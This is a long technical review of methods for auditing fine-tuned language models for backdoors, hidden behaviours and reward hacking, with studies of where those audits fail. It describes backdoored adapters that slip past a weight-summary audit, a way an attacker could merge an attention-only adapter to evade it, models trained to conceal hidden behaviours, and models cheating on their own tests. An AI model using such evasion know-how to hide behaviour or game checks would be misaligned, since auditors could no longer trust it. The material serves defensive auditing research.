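The weight summary worked well for full fine-tuning. The reviewer described the backdoor correctly in all 40 cases and flagged only 7 of another 320 clean models. When Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the backdoor, the reviewer flagged none of the 47 backdoored models. Deleting the same number of other rows made almost no difference.

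The backdoor also worked in all 48 adapters, activating on at least 95% of prompts containing the trigger in each. An auditor who relied on the weight summary would have approved them all.

### Why the adapters looked clean

The MLP table was empty for every adapter because Bulut had adapted only attention matrices. Training left the last MLP's weights unchanged, and the script always feeds it the same token embeddings, so its outputs for the 115 tokens didn't change. A modified attention block can still affect this MLP by changing its input, but the script can't detect that.

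The directions table still had entries, but it listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 backdoored adapters, and the reviewer flagged none of those.

Using only the top 16 directions can't explain this failure, because the adapters had ranks of 8 and 16, so 16 directions covered everything they changed in the matrices included in the table. By contrast, in three fully fine-tuned models that Bulut examined while designing the page, the top 16 directions held only 15% to 19% of the squared norm of an MLP update in the median layer. Yet the table revealed more about the full fine-tunes than about the adapters.

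More likely, the directions were hard to interpret. An attention block could write an intermediate signal that doesn't resemble the word "invalid" but that later, unchanged MLPs turn into it. The table also leaves out changes to the query and key matrices, which affect which tokens a head attends to rather than what it writes.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of low rank, because the adapters also left every MLP unchanged. Bulut limits the conclusion to this page and these two LoRA configurations. Adding adapters to the MLPs would fill the empty table and might expose the backdoor. Fully training only the attention matrices would show whether low rank worsens the problem.

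An attacker could exploit the gap in either case. A supplier could train an attention-only adapter, merge it into the original weights and deliver the result as an ordinary model, and the MLP table would still be empty. Bulut did not test the method against attackers who know it. An auditor who sees an empty table should at least recognize that the page contains no evidence about that part of the model.

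In fully fine-tuned models, the summary also missed backdoors that differed from the one Bulut designed it for. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to ".localhost", but only 6 of 15 that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the host name. The MLP table can reveal a change only at tokens that appear in the example answers, and it works best when the backdoor replaces a whole token.

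The output comparison found most of the backdoors without the trigger, which weakens the original argument for reading weights. In the rank-one example, aᵀx was exactly zero on ordinary prompts, but in these models the backdoor evidently made "invalid" slightly more likely even when the phrase was absent. The comparison could detect an increase from 0.01% to 0.02%, which would almost never show up in generated text. An attacker might be able to prevent this increase by training the model to match the original probabilities on ordinary prompts, so Bulut's results don't make weight audits unnecessary.

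### A detector built for adapters

A purpose-built method can detect backdoors in adapters from their weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) computed five statistics for each of an adapter's four attention updates, including the size of the update, how much its largest singular value dominated, and how heavy-tailed its entries were. For each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they trained a simple classifier on the resulting 20 numbers. It made no mistakes on 50 poisoned and 50 benign test adapters per family.

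This was an easier problem than Bulut's. The classifier was trained on 100 poisoned adapters with the same two triggers and the same poisoning rates as the test set, whereas Bulut's reviewer had no labelled backdoors to learn from. Each adapter also changed only layer 21, the layer the classifier read.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues then moved the adapter to other layers and measured how well they could separate poisoned adapters from benign ones. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 for layer 3, 0.07 for layer 9, 0.79 for layer 21 and 0.74 for layer 27. Changing the rank at layer 21 had less effect, with scores between 0.61 and 0.79.

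Each of these scores is an average of four measures, rescaled so that the worst setting tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. They are not detection rates, so although layer 9's score of 0.07 puts it near the bottom of the settings tested, detection there could still be better than chance. The researchers read whichever layer they had adapted, so the low scores show that backdoors in early layers were harder to recognise even when the auditor read the right layer. An auditor who read only layer 21 of a model adapted at layer 9 would find no weight difference.

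The classifier could succeed even when the backdoor was unreadable as text. The poisoned adapters made the model output "HACKED", so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked for a related token among the 20 that best matched the strongest direction of one Llama update. They recorded a rank of 21 if none appeared. The first related token had an average rank of 4.75 when 5% of the training data was poisoned, and 20.35 when 1% was. Bulut's reviewer depended on readable tokens, which may partly explain why it failed on adapters.

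Statistics that don't reveal what an adapter does may detect narrow training in general. Bulut points out that, as far as is known, no earlier detector had been tested on clean models trained to follow a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. An adapter that adds a company's name to certain answers might look just as suspicious as a poisoned one. Bulut also cites an audit for deliberately removed refusals in which the weight signal responds to any low-rank edit. Such a signal would raise false alarms on harmless adapters and could miss refusal removal done through full fine-tuning.

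### Keeping only the strongest direction

Some auditors use the weight difference to build a modified model, which they then question. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) does this with rank truncation, which keeps only the largest singular component of each weight difference, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and adds it to the original model.

The test used AuditBench's 56 LoRA models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to one AI company's researchers. All the models had been further trained not to confess. The auditors asked each truncated model 15 questions meant to draw out a confession, and another language model used the answers to make ten guesses about the behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

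The results depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. Success rates were 85% to 98% for models trained on synthetic documents that described the behaviour, but only 18% to 38% for models trained on conversations that demonstrated it. Ordinary prompting succeeded about 40% of the time on the second group, so truncation gave no advantage there.

The method's developers suggest that the strongest direction contains the hidden behaviour and that weaker ones contain the training to conceal it. They acknowledge that this is speculative. The difference between models trained on documents and models trained on conversations may have a simpler explanation. Before the concealment training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%. The conversation-trained models may have been less able to describe their behaviour in the first place,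 and removing the concealment can't give them that ability.

Truncation also relies on a property of these particular adapters. The share of a matrix's squared norm that it keeps is

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) = 1 / stable rank

In the AuditBench adapter that the developers examined most closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so truncation kept at least half of the update. Truncation can keep far less after full fine-tuning. Altaf measured a stable rank of 9.7% of the maximum for a fully fine-tuned model. For a matrix with 896 possible directions, that is a stable rank of about 87, so truncation would keep only about 1% of the update.

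Even among adapters, some spread their behaviour over more directions than others. The developers tried truncation on a model that had learned through LoRA to exploit 52 biases of a reward model (a model that scores answers during training), and the stable ranks were much higher than in AuditBench.

| Rank kept | Biases found in ten guesses | Did the investigator suspect reward models? |
|---|---|---|
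| 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

An auditor who stopped at rank 1 would have found nothing wrong with a model that had dozens of trained biases. This is only one model, but the failure is worrying because the auditor could not have detected it from the truncated model's answers. Calculating the stable rank first would at least show how much of the update the truncation discards.

As in Bulut's experiment, a second method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* got good results without reading weights. It exaggerates the differences between two models' next-token scores while generating text. The method matched rank truncation on AuditBench, and also worked when the original model was unavailable and the auditors compared against a copy with safety instructions instead.

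### Are model organisms unusually easy to read?

Auditors usually test their methods on model organisms, and narrow training may make these models easier to read than models with naturally acquired problems. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms based on seven models. They ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. The average differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the differences matched words such as "culinary", and adding the differences to the model's activations made it write about cakes.

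An auditing agent that could use these differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with the models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always favouring text about cakes. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along the trace with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary web text improved in two. Mixing in unrelated text also weakened the traces, even at one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning documents. When the mix had equal amounts of each, no agent's descriptions of the fine-tuning averaged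 more than 2 out of 5.

### Low rank or narrow data?

Because so many organisms are LoRA models, the traces could in principle come from the adapters rather than the narrow data. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 organisms from two models with about one billion parameters each, all with full fine-tuning. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often.

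One audit used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. A second model then tried to name the audited model's quirk from the oracle's descriptions of activation differences on unrelated prompts.

| How the model acquired its quirk | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, with the quirk mixed into the original preference training | 10.8% |
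| Learned from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Learned from a teacher trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Learned from a teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Matches averaged 41.1%, compared with at most 6.4% for false matches between quirks, so full fine-tuning also leaves readable traces. The traces therefore don't require a low-rank update. But Szablewski and colleagues trained no LoRA versions for comparison, so adapters might still make the traces stronger.

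The second row is the closest to how a quirk might arise in practice. The researchers repeated a whole stage of the model's original training, with examples of the quirk making up less than 2.5% of the data. The low accuracy supports the idea that narrow data makes organisms easy to read, but these models also saw far more examples and were often trained at a lower learning rate. The models in the last three rows learned from another model's answers. They were harder to read than directly trained models, even though they showed their quirks about as often.

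Diluting the training data hid behaviours less reliably in Szablewski and colleagues' study than in Minder and colleagues' study. When Szablewski and colleagues mixed quirk examples with an equal amount of unrelated data, accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. The results may differ partly because the studies held different things constant. Minder and colleagues kept the number of quirk examples fixed, and in one Llama model the false facts became weaker as the traces faded. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the quirk equally strong, so their comparison is the better test of whether dilution hides a behaviour.

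Activation differences thus seem to be easy to read mainly because the training data is narrow, but narrow data doesn't guarantee that rank truncation will work. Drake and Eberstadt's fully fine-tuned medical model was also trained on narrow data, yet it took as many as 256 directions to recover nearly all of its misalignment. A rank-1 adapter can produce similar behaviour, so how much an auditor can learn from one direction depends on the training method as well as the data.

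AuditBench can't separate these two influences because each of its models was trained with LoRA on a single behaviour. Retraining some models with full fine-tuning on the same data, and others with LoRA on much broader data, would show which influence makes truncation succeed. Until then, the 85% to 98% success rate applies to adapters trained on documents about one behaviour, and an auditor has little reason to expect similar results on a fully fine-tuned commercial model.

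## How can a researcher check whether a restricted analysis is misleading?

Many of the errors in earlier sections would have shown up in a comparison that the researcher didn't make. Five comparisons are especially useful.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on random parts of the same size | Treating a part as special when almost any part would give the same result |
| Repeat it on the parts left out | Missing another location that works as well or matters more |
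| Measure how much of the behaviour the chosen part removes and restores | Mistaking one contribution for the whole cause |
| Compare partial gradients with full gradients on a small sample | Blaming the wrong training examples |
| Vary the training method and the random seed | Mistaking a side effect of LoRA, or of one training run, for a general property of the behaviour |

### An invented example

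The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose fine-tuning makes a 32-layer model give harmful answers to 60 of 100 test prompts, while the original model gives none. A probe works best at layers 12 to 15, so a researcher puts the original weights back in those four layers. Harmful answers fall from 60 to 12, and the researcher concludes that the behaviour is located there. The table adds the tests that the researcher skipped.

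| Layers returned to their original weights | Harmful answers, of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| 12 to 15, where the probe worked best | 12 |
| Four random layers (median of 20 sets) | 15 |
| 20 to 23, the best block among the layers left out | 10 |
| All except 12 to 15 | 3 |

Seven of the 20 random sets reduce harmful answers to 12 or fewer. If b of m random sets do at least as well as the chosen one, the probability of such a good result from a random choice is about

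p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Here p is 8/21, or 0.38, so the chosen layers don't stand out from the random sets. If no random set had matched them, p would have been 1/21, or 0.048, so twenty is about the fewest random sets that can meet the usual 5% threshold.

The researcher should also report two shares:

share removed = (fine-tuned − without the part) / (fine-tuned − original)

share restored = (part alone − original) / (fine-tuned − original)

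Undoing the changes in layers 12 to 15 removes 80% of the behaviour, but applying only those changes restores just 5%. If the layers' effects added up, the two shares would be equal. The gap suggests that the behaviour needs changes in many layers at once, so undoing almost any four of them disrupts it. The researcher should also check that the hybrid models still answer ordinary questions, because a broken model also gives few harmful answers.

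### Choosing the comparison sets

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the random check to a small transformer that classifies jets of particles. A circuit of six of the model's 16 attention heads had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with an average of 0.869 for 200 random sets of six. Eight of the random sets did at least as well as the circuit (p = 0.045). A random set shares about two heads with the circuit on average, so drawing sets only from the other ten heads would be a useful second test.

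Random sets should resemble the chosen set in every way except the one being tested. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which detects factual errors from neuron activity, used 250 random sets, each with the same number of neurons in each layer as the chosen set, to separate the effect of choosing particular neurons from the effect of choosing particular layers. On the question set TriviaQA, the chosen neurons beat the random average at every set size from 4 to 256 neurons, most clearly when the sets were small.

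Comparing the chosen parameters with a well-matched random set can still miss an error. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that a 0.6-billion-parameter model needed for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model needed a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. It is therefore useful to swap in activations from similar prompts as well as compare with a random set.

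Yavuz also tested whether separate parts of a group of neurons could have the same effect. One question asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying 12 neurons' activations from a question about who the main character is changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, such a group changed the model's preference in 28 cases, and Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of these cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference alone. This was more common when the model only weakly preferred the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for a weak preference after seeing some of the results. Wang and Veitch found that edits can be just as unspecific when they edited single heads at random.

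Testing the remaining parts one at a time may not be enough, because they can compensate for one another. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained four-layer transformers to sort numbers and looked for components with large gradients whose removal did little harm. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye calls this 14 times the damage that single removals predict, but that ratio compares the joint loss with the average loss for one component. The ratio is also higher because Ye picked components whose individual effects were small. Even so, four separate losses of this size would add up to only about 12 points.

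### Full gradients on a small sample

A first-order influence score is a sum over layers, so a researcher can calculate the full score without ever holding a full gradient in memory:

1. Choose one output, 100 random training examples and the examples that the partial gradient ranks highest.
2. Compute the output's gradient for one group of layers and keep it.
3. For each training example, compute the gradient for the same layers, take the inner product and discard the gradient.
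4. Repeat this for every other group, including the embeddings and output layer, and add up each example's results.
5. Compare the full ranking with the partial one.

With 100 random examples, a measured rank correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.63, which is precise enough to tell a poor match from a good one. The top-ranked examples need a separate check because a random sample may contain none of the rare documents that matter most. The comparison should also match the intended use, since partial gradients can rank single examples in the wrong order and still agree well with full gradients on batches.

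### Other methods and seeds

To test the effect of the training method, a researcher has to keep the data fixed, as Drake and Eberstadt did when they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. The random seed can matter as much as the method. In one of Ye's sorting models, the size of a component's gradient had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the accuracy lost by removing it, but in another model that differed only in its seed, the correlation was −0.18.

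Agreement between models needs its own random baseline. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the top ten attention heads in different versions of a model that predicts steps in formal proofs. The heads overlapped heavily when the selection rule always broke ties the same way, but far less when it broke ties at random. Much of the apparent agreement had therefore come from the consistent tie-breaking.

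### Why gradient size is a weak guide

The size of a layer's gradients, which researchers often use to choose layers, doesn't show what the model would lose without that layer or how much capacity the layer needs to learn a task. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the weights. In Ye's experiments, the average correlation between gradient size and the effect of removing a layer was 0.72 for reversing a list but only 0.27 for sorting one. *CascadeFormer* (2026) rescaled the gradients during training so that they were the same size in every layer, but this did not restore the importance of later layers.

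In *When Gradient Importance Lies*, Sawant (2026) tested whether gradient size shows which layers need more adapter capacity. Sawant trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The training used three adapter set-ups, all with the same total rank.

| Adapter ranks | Accuracy on 200 problems |
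|---|---|
| 32 in every layer | 74.5% |
| 20 to 40, in proportion to gradient size | 70.0% |
| 16 to 48, assigned at random | 67.5% |

These differences are within the noise. Treating the three sets of answers as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +13 points for the 4.5-point advantage of equal ranks. Detecting a true difference of that size four times out of five would take about 1,500 problems per model. Each set-up was also trained only once, so the study can't show how much accuracy varies between seeds. Sawant calls the result preliminary. The random control was meant to shuffle the gradient-based ranks, but its ranks covered a wider range, so it differed in more than their order.

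The study's gradient measurements are more informative. When ranks were assigned at random, a layer's rank had a correlation of 0.972 with its share of the total adapter gradient. Layer 1's share rose from 3.09% to 4.21% when its rank increased from 32 to 48, and layer 10's fell from 3.93% to 2.85% when its rank decreased to 16. Sawant concludes that rank determines how important a layer appears.

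Much of this follows from the formula for the adapter gradient. The gradient for B is sGAᵀ, and each extra row in A adds a column to it, so its norm grows roughly with the square root of the rank. This alone predicts shares of about 3.8% for layer 1 and 2.8% for layer 10. Sawant argues that parameter counts can't fully explain the effect because it also appears among weight matrices of identical size, but the adapters on those matrices had different ranks. Adapter gradients are therefore comparable between layers only if the ranks are equal or the researcher corrects for the difference.

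### Studies that report gains

Zhang and colleagues make the strongest case for using gradients to place adapters. They compared five places for a single adapter in Llama 3.1 8B. An adapter at the matrix with the largest expected adapter gradient averaged 63.0 over seven tests, while one at a matrix with about a ninth of that gradient averaged 55.8. Adapters on every attention matrix averaged 60.2. However, they tried a single adapter at only five of the model's 224 candidate matrices. The best-scoring matrix was also the only one of the five that was a second MLP matrix, so the type of matrix may explain part of its advantage.

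The best matrix also ranked first before any fine-tuning, and it stayed first on instructions, mathematics and code. It may be a good general place for an adapter, but a ranking that is the same for every task can't show where the model produces a particular behaviour.

In *Aletheia*, Saket (2026) put adapters only on the half of the layers with the largest gradients. Compared with putting adapters on every layer, this cut training time by 16% to 28% in ten models, with broadly similar test scores. But a random half would probably save about as much time, so the result supports training fewer layers more than it supports choosing them by gradient.

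Other studies did test their chosen layers against the same number of random layers. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) chose layers using a short calibration run, *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) compared the similarity of activations, and *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) used activation probes.

| Study | Measure | Chosen layers | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* | Perplexity (lower is better) | 12.3 | 16.4 |
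| *Where to Adapt Matters* | Mathematics accuracy | 52.2% | 51.4% |
| *Where to Adapt Matters* | Commonsense accuracy | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| *Beyond Static Snapshots* | Scheduling accuracy | 39.8% | 40.7% |

The choice of layers seems to matter in some settings but not in others. The perplexity result comes from putting adapters on 12 of 36 layers, where choosing layers had its largest advantage over picking them at random. With adapters on all 36 layers, perplexity fell to 5.75, so adding layers helped more than choosing them well.

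### Gradient routing

Instead of searching for a behaviour after training, researchers can decide in advance where it will go. Gradient routing does this by controlling which parameters each training example may change. The largest experiments so far date from October 2026. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the method to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. Their method has five steps:

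1. Freeze the original model and add two groups of new neurons to every MLP, a "retain" adapter and a "forget" adapter.
2. Train with both adapters switched on, while a monitor flags the hacks it can recognise.
3. Let unflagged answers update both adapters, but let flagged answers update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. Also train with only the retain adapter switched on, in a setting without hacks, so that the model learns to work without the forget adapter.
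5. Delete the forget adapter after training.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved number puzzles and returned the code that tested its own answers. It could cheat in three ways, and the monitor recognised only one. The model cheated on 4.7% of puzzles before reinforcement learning.

| Training | Puzzles with cheating |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged answers | about 26% |
| Both adapters trained on everything, forget adapter deleted | about 22% |
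| Gradient routing, both adapters on | up to 38% |
| Gradient routing, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% |

The second row is the essential control because it shows that deleting half of the new neurons doesn't remove the behaviour unless training has routed the behaviour to those neurons. After routing and deletion, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

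The forms of cheating that the monitor couldn't recognise hardly appeared during this training, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether deletion would remove them. These forms were common in some of the simpler tasks that Ward and colleagues gave a much smaller model, and deletion worked there too. But when the researchers changed which form the monitor recognised in an addition task, the final model still cheated about 60% of the time.

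Ward and colleagues also tested deleting the forget adapter in other environments. On one set of programming problems, deletion lowered cheating from 39.6% to 9.9%, close to the original model's 11.5%. With four other prompt formats, the adapter had caused little extra cheating, and deleting it lowered task scores by 3 to 7 points, so the adapter had also learned some useful abilities.

A behaviour might also remain after deletion and reappear when the model is prompted for it. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, many of which contained cheating, and then told it to cheat on 99 new tasks. After routing and deletion, the model never cheated. The untrained model cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and a model trained with two adapters but no routing cheated on about 80%.

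Deleting the forget adapter leaves the original model plus the retain adapter. The original model cheated on about 30% of the tasks, so deletion alone can't explain a cheating rate of zero. The retain adapter must therefore have suppressed cheating, which means the behaviour was not located only in the forget adapter. This experiment also had just one training run per method.

Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters localized behaviour less well than MLP adapters. They suggest that this is because two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add to a single update:

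W = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

In the extreme case where each product is a free matrix, both matrices receive the same gradient from every unflagged answer. Each then learns half of any cheating that the monitor misses, so deleting one leaves the other half in place. The MLP adapters have their own neurons, so they don't share an update like this. The explanation is plausible, but it was not tested separately.

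### What the checks cost

| Check | Main cost | Use on the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| Random parts | 2,000 answers for 20 sets and 100 prompts | Practical for edits, but rarely if every set needs its own training run |
| Parts left out | One more search, or 4,096 tests for every subset of 12 neurons | Practical for a few large groups, but not for all combinations |
| Shares removed and restored | Two hybrid models | Practical with the weights from before and after training |
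| Full gradients on a sample | About 400 gradient computations for 100 examples and four groups of layers | Practical for developers |
| Training method and seed | Several training runs, including full fine-tuning | Out of reach for most outside researchers |
| Gradient routing | A new training run with a monitor | Untested above 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning |

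The gradient check adds little training time when layers are processed in groups. Saket measured gradient sizes eight layers at a time, which increased training time by less than 2%. Testing every combination of layers soon becomes impossible, since 32 layers have about 4.3 billion subsets. Memory can also be a limit, even for small groups of neurons. Yavuz could not fit a 32-billion-parameter model on the available hardware. Outside researchers can't run any of these checks on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

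Researchers usually substitute a smaller model from the same family, but the result may not carry over to the larger one, as Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiments with smaller Qwen2.5 models showed.
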